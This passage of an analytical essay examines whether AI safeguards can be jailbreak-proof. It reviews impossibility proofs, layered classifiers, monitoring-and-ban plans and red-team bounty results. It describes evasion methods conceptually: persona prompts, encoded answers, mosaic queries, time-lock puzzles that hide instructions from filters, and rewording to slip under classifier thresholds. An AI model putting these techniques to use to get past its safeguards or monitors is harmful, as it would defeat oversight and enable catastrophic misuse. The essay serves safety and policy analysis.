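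The analogy is weaker for deliberate attacks, because these rules deal mostly with accidents. The FAA's list of external events that manufacturers must consider includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but leaves out "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". A limit of one in a billion per flight hour makes sense for worn parts, because a part does not wear out faster on the flights where its failure would do most harm. A hostile user, however, looks for the cases where failure would do most harm. Regulators do plan for attackers, but under separate security rules. US nuclear plants, for example, must defend against a "design basis threat", an attacking force with characteristics that the regulator specifies in advance, rather than against every possible attack. A robustness standard for AI might similarly have to specify an attacker's assumed skill, time and money.

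Engineers can list the pumps in a reactor, and the explosive in a warhead has a limited number of places to test, but the number of possible prompts is, for practical purposes, unlimited. A limit on the probability of failure also means something different per prompt than per day. If a service handled a billion prompts a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per prompt would happen about once a day.

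The FAA has faced a milder form of this difficulty. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from section 25.1309 because evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine the probabilities. It instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. That may be a better model for AI than a numerical limit that no developer could verify.

### Who goes looking for the failures

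One argument against requiring worst-case robustness at all is that humans don't have it. Skilled manipulators have persuaded cult members to give up their savings, their freedom and sometimes their lives. Yet most people manage well enough, partly because they don't go looking for the argument that would talk them out of their values, and partly because they avoid people who seem to be trying to do so. An AI system might be safe in the same way. A chatbot may have a flaw that some strange string of text would trigger, but it doesn't steer the conversation towards that string, and honest users will rarely stumble on it. On this view, an AI system needs good judgement in the situations it actually meets, and demanding perfection on every conceivable input is unnecessary and a distraction.

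This seems broadly right for a system that only honest people use, and it fits the case of the careless instruction. But it doesn't help much with jailbreaks or prompt injections. Even if the chatbot never looks for its own flaws, thousands of other people do, some with AI tools that automate the search. The comparison with people also fails on scale. A con artist has to work on victims one at a time, and each is different, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and an attacker can try a thousand approaches on it without it remembering the first.

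The search can happen even without a hostile person. Developers often train one AI system using another to judge its answers, and training then rewards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that merely fool it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* is chiefly about this problem. The paper expressed more concern about exploitable judges than about an exploitable main system, which it said need not be dangerous if its aims were good. It also favored research on training methods that tolerate weak judges over further attempts to make the judges unbreakable, partly because many people had already tried the latter with only modest progress.

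How robust a system needs to be therefore depends on who or what can put pressure on it. FAR.AI suggests that developers could protect a vulnerable system by cutting it off from outside networks or restricting it to a short list of users. If that keeps hostile people out, the premise about attackers no longer holds, and neither does most of the case for the strict standard. It would be hard to argue that hostile people are kept away from a public chatbot or an agent that reads email from strangers.

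## The objection that no deployed system can meet the standard

The case for the strict standard is strongest for public chatbots, yet many of the people who build and attack them, Anthropic included, doubt that any chatbot could meet it. The history of ciphers shows that a long record of broken defences doesn't prove a secure one is impossible. Several research groups have therefore tried to prove mathematically that safeguards must fail. Some of their proofs concern refusal training, some concern filters, and one is presented as covering every rule a developer could write. How much these proofs establish depends heavily on their assumptions.

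### What refusal training leaves behind

Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but rarely impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined whether a small remaining probability is safe. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is the bad source, P₊ is the good one, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Better training means a smaller α, but the theorem requires α to be above zero. The two sources must also differ enough that each sentence from the bad source provides, on average, more than β units of evidence about which source produced it. (Formally, β is a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability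 distributions differ.) Finally, whatever the prompt, the bad source's average score must never rise above some negative number γ, on a scale from −1 for the worst behaviour to +1 for the best.

Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, however small. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof relies on a language model's tendency to continue text in keeping with what came before. A prompt in the style of the bad source is evidence that the bad source is writing, and each sentence multiplies the odds of that by roughly e^β. A short prompt can therefore overcome even a tiny α. Suppose log 1/α is 30, so that the bad source starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion. If β is 10 and ε is 0.01, four sentences are enough. Making α another ten trillion times smaller adds only three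 more. These values of α and β fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

Common extra precautions don't change the result much. Starting every conversation with a fixed instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction. Generating n answers and picking the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to that prompt. Conversation helps the defender somewhat, because the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source.

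Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to the prediction. β was about five times higher in the chat model than in a version without alignment training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

The result is worrying because the proof constructs the bad prompt rather than just showing that one exists. But the construction needs text from the bad source, or from a good imitation of it. The behaviours tested were also traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and a model that takes on a malicious persona doesn't learn from it how to give correct instructions for making a pathogen. The theorem concerns a model without filters, so it is a good reason not to rely on refusal training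 alone, particularly when the training only makes a dangerous behaviour rare. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but by their own estimates the limit would have to be a few sentences.

### Judging text by its meaning

If the model cannot be trusted to refuse, a filter has to recognise dangerous text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can do this reliably from what the text means.

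Part of their argument concerns computer programs, which chatbots now write in large numbers. It uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. Here, a program's behaviour means the set of inputs it accepts. If a developer permits some behaviours and forbids others, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted.

A perfect malware detector cannot exist. If it did, we could take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q and then does something malicious if Q ever finishes. The detector's verdict on the new program would reveal whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

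Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but they point out that detecting viruses is hard in practice anyway. More importantly for the strict standard, the theorem only rules out a filter that is right about every program. A filter can still stop all malware by blocking every program that it cannot show to be harmless, though this would also block a lot of good software.

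Their next argument covers text of limited length, so it doesn't depend on infinite memory. They assume that the model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, that the user can decode it, and that an encoded version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden. Their theorem is that the filter must then permit either every possible output up to the length limit or none.

To prove this, suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. For any permitted output, some code would turn a forbidden answer into exactly that text. A filter with access to the text but not the code can't rule this out, so it has to block that output too.

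However, the code itself may contain most of the forbidden information. If a code turns a secret formula into "good morning", the formula is effectively in the code, and anyone who could write that code doesn't need the chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that attackers usually don't know the forbidden answer or the permitted outputs in advance, and would have to use a general method such as encryption. Such methods are still a problem for a filter that checks only answers. The theorem doesn't cover filters that also check the question or the model's internal signals. Anthropic's newer classifiers, described by Cunningham and colleagues, check both.

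Glukhov and colleagues also consider mosaic prompts, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless parts and combines the permitted answers into a forbidden result. Someone who wanted a bakery's secret scone recipe might ask about the flour, the oven temperature and the baking time in separate conversations. A filter that checked each answer separately would allow them all. In the extreme case, two different permitted answers are enough to convey any message, because they can stand for 0 and 1, so only a system with a single possible answer would be completely safe.

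The difficulty for the attacker is knowing S. A chatbot that supplies the letters of the alphabet has supplied every part of a weapons manual, but the letters don't help someone who doesn't know what order to put them in. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

Mosaics require many exchanges, so they don't breach the narrowest version of the strict standard, which concerns one message and one answer. But if the standard covers a whole project, a filter that judges each exchange separately cannot be enough, no matter how accurate it is. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users.

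### Filters that have less computing power than the model

Developers want their filters to use little compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how this can create an opening for attackers. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. They also require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything.

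Let G be any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. The theorem is that there exist a source of harmful prompts G′ and a model M′ such that prompts from G′ get M′ to produce harmful answers, but no filter running much faster than M′ can distinguish them from prompts from G.

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One kind uses the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

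where n is the product of two large secret primes. To calculate f, a computer starts with r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Whoever created n knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that using more computers doesn't help. In the proof, a puzzle of this kind locks a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, while the filter has to decide before it could have solved it.

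Ball and colleagues also show that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a much slower filter fails, as long as it can't break standard cryptography. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them face a related barrier. For output filters, they prove that any model has a counterpart whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it depends on a specially constructed definition of harm.

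All of these results show only that some model defeats the filter. M′ searches its prompts for puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned out to be real. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

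That is a fair warning, particularly for someone filtering a model they didn't build and don't trust. But Ball and colleagues also conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe, which goes further than their theorem. They showed that no external filter that uses little compute works for every possible model, including models designed to defeat it. A developer filtering its own model is in a better position because, for example, it can look inside the model. M′ has to unlock the hidden instruction before obeying it, so a monitor with access to its internal workings could in principle read the instruction at that point.

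The developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a filter this powerful could replace the model, and that someone would then have to make the filter safe. But judging whether a request is dangerous is a narrower job than answering it, and the extra computation might be acceptable if the filter ran only on the most dangerous topics.

A newer proof concerns defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give each prompt x a harm score f(x) and treat it as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They assume that the space of prompts is connected, roughly meaning that it has no gaps, and that the score changes smoothly across it. The defence D turns each prompt x into D(x). They prove that no defence can have all three of these properties when some prompts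 are safe and others are unsafe:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It preserves usefulness, so D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

Suppose prompts lie along a line, with harm scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The defence has to leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe.

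A prompt exactly at the threshold isn't much of a disaster, and a developer could set the threshold well below the level of real danger, as Anthropic does with its safety margin. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if harm rises faster near the threshold than the defence can reduce it. Ordinary refusals also aren't continuous, because a small change in a request can turn a full answer into a refusal. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorems don't cover output filters, human review or classifiers that reject prompts.

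They report checking the full theory in Lean, software that verifies mathematical reasoning step by step. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that real chatbots satisfy those assumptions.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a defence that it describes as guaranteed, and says that developers can apply it to any language model without access to the model's internals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the impossibility proofs, because a guarantee can hold under conditions the proofs don't cover. The guarantee's value would depend on whether real attackers have to stay within those conditions.

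### A proof about every set of rules

The proof that NIST publicised in June 2026, by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the institute, is much more ambitious. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) criticises earlier results, including those of Wolf and Glukhov and their colleagues, for relying on strong assumptions that may not hold in practice. He says his own proof assumes only that AI systems work by computation. He also defines guardrails very broadly, to include training-data cleaning, filters, approval procedures and monitoring.

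Let Π be a developer's policy and Γ_Π the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. A checker C_Π(T, p) returns 1 only if T is a true statement about these prompts and p is a proof of T that it can verify. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C_Π(T, p) ≠ 1 for all p.

In other words, every checker leaves some truth unproved. This adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The proof goes like this:

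1. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
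4. This program can be very short. Apart from a fixed part, it only needs to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is about 20 bits.
5. For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. If it ever output x, it would disprove the statement that the checker had just accepted.
6. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't prove the statement for any x, even though it is true for infinitely many.

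Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The truth that the checker can't prove is about how long a program must be to output x, not whether x is harmful, and the proof never shows that x gets past a filter. In fact, Vassilev defines the prompts in Γ_Π as ones that the policy blocks.

A policy whose only rule is to refuse every prompt shows the gap. The theorem still holds, because there are still unprovable truths about program lengths, but no prompt gets through. One rule is a finite set, so the claim in NIST's announcement that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust needs a further condition to be true, presumably that the system remains useful.

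Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. But that limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a developer could in principle label every one as safe or dangerous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Vassilev rightly says that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all, but that makes the task impractical, not logically impossible.

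Other papers apply similar mathematics to AI in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can determine whether a sufficiently powerful AI system is aligned, and Gödel's theorem to argue that a system may be safe even though nobody can prove it within a given formal framework. The lack of a proof therefore doesn't show that a jailbreak exists. The lack of a general procedure also doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification, although no method could do the same for every program. However, they wrote seL4 with the proof in mind, and large language models aren't built that way.

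*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes furthest. It argues that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the traditional engineering sense, because safety engineers have to list the situations a system may face, and people use AI precisely where those situations can't be listed. Yet aviation regulators already handle situations too varied to list, as their rules on evacuation equipment show.

### A bad prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it

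Even if Vassilev's conclusion were correct, it would show only that a bad prompt exists. Safety depends on whether somebody can find it, and how much time, skill and money that takes.

Encryption shows that an input that defeats a system can exist and still be practically impossible to find. Anyone who guesses the key to an encrypted file can read the file. But the shortest version of the Advanced Encryption Standard has 2^128 possible keys, and a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Nobody treats the key's existence as a reason not to use encryption, or not to require banks to use it.

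Chatbots may be far easier to attack than encryption. Cryptographers have strong reasons to believe that finding a key is hard, and nobody has a comparable argument for jailbreaks. The theorems don't settle whether jailbreaks are easy or hard to find, so only testing can show how hard it is for a particular system. The result of Wolf and colleagues comes closest to an estimate, because it limits the length of the bad prompt and gives a way to construct one. But a short prompt can still be hard to find, just as a password of 20 random characters is short but hard to guess.

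Vassilev's own standard, as he describes it in NIST's announcement, is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends testing constantly to find bad prompts before attackers do, updating the guardrails continuously, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He notes that his proof doesn't tell attackers how to construct a bad prompt, and that a prompt that beats the old rules may fail against the new ones. This advice is sensible, and it would be hard to justify if the mere existence of a bad prompt made defence futile.

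### Safety at the price of usefulness

A system that refuses everything meets the strict standard but is worthless, so most of the proofs exclude it in some way. Ball and colleagues require filters to accept innocent prompts. Rice's theorem doesn't apply if the developer permits no behaviour at all. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a defence could replace every prompt with the same safe one, but that every user would then get the same response.

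Many systems fall between this one and a chatbot that answers anything harmless. Glukhov and colleagues describe one that allows only pre-approved inputs and outputs. It would work like a large lookup table, and its owner could in principle check every combination, although that might be extremely expensive. An airline could use something similar to answer questions about baggage, but this design would be much less useful for writing software or discussing a novel.

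The theorems show that some safeguards can't be perfect without losing some usefulness, but they don't show how much a developer would have to give up. The strict standard concerns only catastrophic harm, so a developer could refuse a very wide range of requests about dangerous pathogens and still answer nearly everything else. Virologists would lose a valuable tool, and some disguised dangerous requests might still get through. But it is easier to build a filter that is allowed to block many harmless requests than one that must separate dangerous requests from harmless ones exactly.

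Most of the results also assume that the model can still produce something dangerous. Vassilev limits his conclusions to systems that contain undesirable information, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues doesn't apply if α is zero. A developer could therefore avoid the limits these results describe by removing the dangerous capability, if it could do so reliably. *The Alignment Trap* also lists limiting capability as a way to avoid the problem it describes.

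### What software law asks for

Software developers face the same mathematical limits. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it behaves securely. Governments regulate software security anyway. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, for example, bars manufacturers from selling digital products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and requires them to deal with new ones during a support period. A manufacturer can comply without proving that its product has no flaws.

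This is a good answer to the claim that an unattainable ideal rules out binding requirements, but it supports a less demanding rule than the strict standard. The Act's rule on known vulnerabilities is closer to a duty to fix known jailbreaks than to a ban on all jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks may also be harder to manage than software flaws. Vassilev says that finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in traditional software has often taken the resources of a state, whereas AI systems accept ordinary language, which offers practically unlimited ways to hide a harmful purpose. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but Vassilev doubts that a single patch will keep a language model secure. A law modelled on software rules would therefore probably have to require continual testing as well as repairs.

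### Which version of the strict standard survives

The theorems are a strong argument against a regulator requiring proof that no prompt can get a forbidden answer out of a general-purpose model that still has dangerous knowledge. They show that refusal training can't be relied on if it leaves a distinct bad behaviour in place, that output filters can't recognise every coded answer, and that no low-compute external filter works for all models, though they don't prove that every model would fail. There is also no general method for proving that a system is safe. A developer could comply only by making the model much less useful, removing the dangerous knowledge, or finding a special proof for its own system, and nobody has produced such a proof for a frontier model.

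A rule could require that no attacker with a stated amount of skill, time and money be able to find a prompt that causes a catastrophe. The theorems don't show that this rule is impossible to meet. It may still be too hard to meet, but the evidence for that would have to come from attacks on real systems.

The proofs also don't refute the version of the standard that applies to outcomes, under which no single prompt may lead to a catastrophe. None of them covers what happens after a system gives a forbidden answer. That answer might not lead to a disaster, because the user needs a hundred more or because an agent doesn't have permission to carry out the dangerous action. Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes many such measures, but his proof doesn't show that they fail.

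US officials reportedly asked for guardrails that nobody can bypass. They could have meant that no bypass exists, or that no one is able to find and use one. There are good mathematical reasons to reject the first demand, but they don't show whether Anthropic could have met the second.

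## The view that several layers together should hold

A developer who accepts that someone will eventually jailbreak the model can still try to prevent the catastrophe through defence in depth. The strict standard then applies to the deployed system rather than to the model alone.

### A misuser has to escape detection every time

In 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued in an online post that the risk of catastrophic misuse was a reason to make models more robust. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research mostly agreed, but replied in a comment that the post underrated other defences. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024) turned the comment into a plan for a company that sells access to a dangerous model. Greenblatt thought the plan could work even if the model was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

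For biology, the plan combines identity checks, monitoring, expert review and bans, and relies on an attacker needing hundreds of answers. Customers who want help with biology use a separate service and submit a document such as a passport, so that a banned user can't easily return under another name. The price might be five times the normal one, partly to pay for the checks. The monitoring models differ so that a prompt that gets past one may fail against another. Some use a weaker base model, some get only the question or only the answer, and some get a paraphrase or a version with parts missing. However, a monitor with less information is worse at detecting misuse in general. Experts might read the most suspicious 1% of exchanges. Even an attempted jailbreak leads to a permanent ban.

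These monitors don't need to be very accurate. When one success is enough for the attacker, repeated attempts favour the attacker. Here one detection is enough for the defender. If the monitors catch each dangerous query with probability d, and the project takes n queries, the chance of catching the attacker at some point is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

Greenblatt supposes that experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and that this catches a competent attacker's query just 5% of the time. Over 100 queries, the chance of detection is still 99.4%. It falls quickly for shorter projects:

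| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of detection, at 5% per query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 5% |

The lower rows matter because Greenblatt concedes that a handful of very good answers might be enough. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people each tried a 100-query project, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped detection. Greenblatt therefore thinks the developer should close the service or greatly improve its monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the model's help.

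The formula also assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching each query. Suppose instead that 95% of skilled attackers have a technique that the monitors never recognise, and the other 5% use one that the monitors always recognise. The monitors still catch 5% of dangerous queries on average, but 95% of the attackers finish the project, however many questions they ask. Greenblatt answers that attackers can't perfect such a technique without practising on the real system, and that this practice gets them banned. Since they could also practise on open-weight models, he proposes a test in which a team of biologists and AI experts is free to rehearse on a mock-up. If the team then makes about 50 varied bioterrorism queries, the developer should almost certainly catch them.

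For cyber attacks, Greenblatt tolerates far more failures. Thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that isn't vastly better than they are does damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. He estimates that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminals below 100,000 queries, which implies an average of $1,000 in damage per query. Lighter checks would then be enough, which helps because a developer can't easily move programming skills to a separate service or ask every customer for a passport. Cheap monitors would check everything, and people would read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. If the estimated damage grew too large, the developer could start checking identities.

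That estimate is less convincing in 2026. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. One critical flaw in widely used software could cause far more than $1,000 of damage, so an average over many routine queries is a poor guide to the damage the worst query could do.

### The layers around Fable 5

The first of Fable 5's several layers is refusal training, which is probably the easiest to defeat. Behind it, classifiers sort cyber requests into four groups. Anthropic wants to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water system. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as writing working exploits, which both professional security testers and criminals do routinely. It wants to allow benign work such as debugging and installing patches. The remaining group, "low-risk dual use", includes looking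 for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic isn't very worried about this group, but it blocks a large part of it as a safety margin.

The margin comes from lowering the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score above 70. If the developer blocks everything above 70, an attacker who rewords a request to lower its score from 75 to 65 gets through. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the reworded request is blocked, but so are many harmless questions. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says that the jailbreaks reported up to the end of June only got through requests that were within this margin or ambiguous.

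When a request is blocked, the fallback to Opus 4.8 gives an honest user a reasonable answer and an attacker only what a less capable model already offers. This works only as long as the less capable model isn't dangerous itself.

Fable 5 notifies users when it falls back to a weaker model, so an attacker learns at once that a wording has failed. Greenblatt also suggests sending suspicious queries to a weaker model, but warns that this lets users refine their attempts. If three independent layers each let through one wording in ten, finding a wording that gets past all three takes about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who could tell which layer had stopped each attempt, and could solve the layers one at a time, might need only about 30. Silent monitoring followed by a ban reveals less to attackers, but honest users would not know why the system had given them a weaker answer.

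After the conversation, Anthropic can search its stored records, which may reveal a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking questions.

The last layer is repair. Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can replace one without retraining the model itself. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the government's order. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to damage a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. Greenblatt suggests automating much of this work. A system would read the forums where people share jailbreaks, test each new one and generate training examples for the classifiers, and a person would approve the update. The developer would also search recent traffic for anyone who had already used the jailbreak.

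### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published test results for two generations of its classifiers. For the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By Anthropic's count, 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the attacks took about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the model gives without safeguards.

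The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, where the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

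In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by classifiers. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, though nobody managed this in the first five days. Anthropic points out that a real attack would be harder, because an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also didn't repair the classifiers during the week. The participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, and under Greenblatt's plan the developer would aim to ban them long before that. The result shows that these classifiers weren't robust on their own, but not how well they would have worked alongside bans and repairs.

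Cunningham and colleagues then found further weaknesses in the separate filters and tested three replacements. The first was a single classifier for the whole exchange. The second added a classifier that needs little compute as a screen. The third, the production version, uses a probe as the screen and combines its score with the stronger classifier's. The table shows the number of serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

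| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier as screen | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe as screen (production version) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in efficiency, since Anthropic estimates that the production version adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that fall can't be due to the new architecture.

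The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four in the same number of attempts. But even if the new system were no better, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the attempts were independent. The two tests also used different models and partly different questions and prizes.

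Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with the low-compute classifier, but experts outside the programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. That testers found no universal jailbreak for the production version is therefore only modest evidence about what the most skilled attackers could do.

Evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive much worse advice than the model can give. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

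### Whether the layers fail together

Three layers protect much better than one only if different attacks defeat them. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the same attacks defeat all three, the share is one in ten, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even if only 1% of attacks defeat all three layers and the layers' other failures are independent, about 1.1% get through, more than ten times as many as when all failures are independent.

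Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. To keep the holes from lining up, they trained the input classifier to block requests designed to get an answer past the output classifier.

The best public evidence on whether this works comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They ran a probe and two ordinary classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. This is probably because the probe uses the protected model's internal calculations, which contain signals that a separate classifier can't get from the text.

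This is at most evidence of partial independence. The team trained the probe and the classifiers on the same kind of data, so they may share blind spots. It also tuned each pair's weighting on the same attacks it used to measure success, which makes the combinations look better than they are. Most importantly, the team tested a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the combined system and search for the rare prompts that defeat both parts.

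Adding a second classifier doesn't always add a second layer of defense. In Anthropic's two-stage design, an attack that the first-stage screen misses gets through even if the stronger classifier would have caught it. The extra protection comes from combining the scores from both stages.

Safeguards of different kinds should be less likely to fail to the same attack. A forged passport might get someone through an identity check, but it doesn't help them get past a classifier. But human review usually depends on automated monitors to select what people read. If a jailbreak makes an exchange look innocent, the reviewers may never see it, and the user won't be banned. Reading everything would be very expensive. At 12 seconds a message, a subscriber who sends 300 messages a month would take up an hour of a reviewer's time, which could cost most of a $20 subscription. Greenblatt suggests also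 reading a few randomly chosen queries from each user, which would sometimes catch what the monitors miss.

Neither of Anthropic's papers reports how often adaptive attackers defeat each layer separately and how often they defeat all of them together, and the calculation requires both figures. The layers are probably closer to independent against someone trying old templates from the internet, but it is safer to assume they share weaknesses when a skilled attacker designs a prompt against the whole system. Under the aviation rule on multiple failures, a developer could not yet claim the one-in-a-thousand figure.

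### Answers that nobody can take back

Bans and later review are also limited because they act after the model has answered. Greenblatt's plan deals with this by assuming that the attacker needs many answers, but someone who sends 100 questions in an afternoon could have every answer before an expert reads the first one. Greenblatt therefore suggests automatically pausing any user who has many queries awaiting review. This would also interrupt some honest researchers, and it wouldn't help if the monitors had flagged nothing.

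Attackers may also need fewer answers as models improve. A novice who has to ask for help at every step makes many requests that could be detected, while someone whose agent could carry out most of a cyber attack from one instruction would make few. A model that could design a pathogen better than any human expert might reveal something dangerous in its first reply. Such a model would also attract governments and other well-funded attackers, who could easily replace banned accounts. Refusal training and classifiers would then have to prevent nearly all the harm, and there would be much less reason to rely on bans.

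Greenblatt accepts that better robustness in individual models would help considerably, but he claims that a developer might not need it for models that give the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. That seems reasonable for the models he had in mind, if the monitoring works as well as he assumes.

### Repairs depend on reports from outside

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Its own testers and monitors find some, but outsiders find others, including the Fable 5 bypass. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that most developers make it difficult for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

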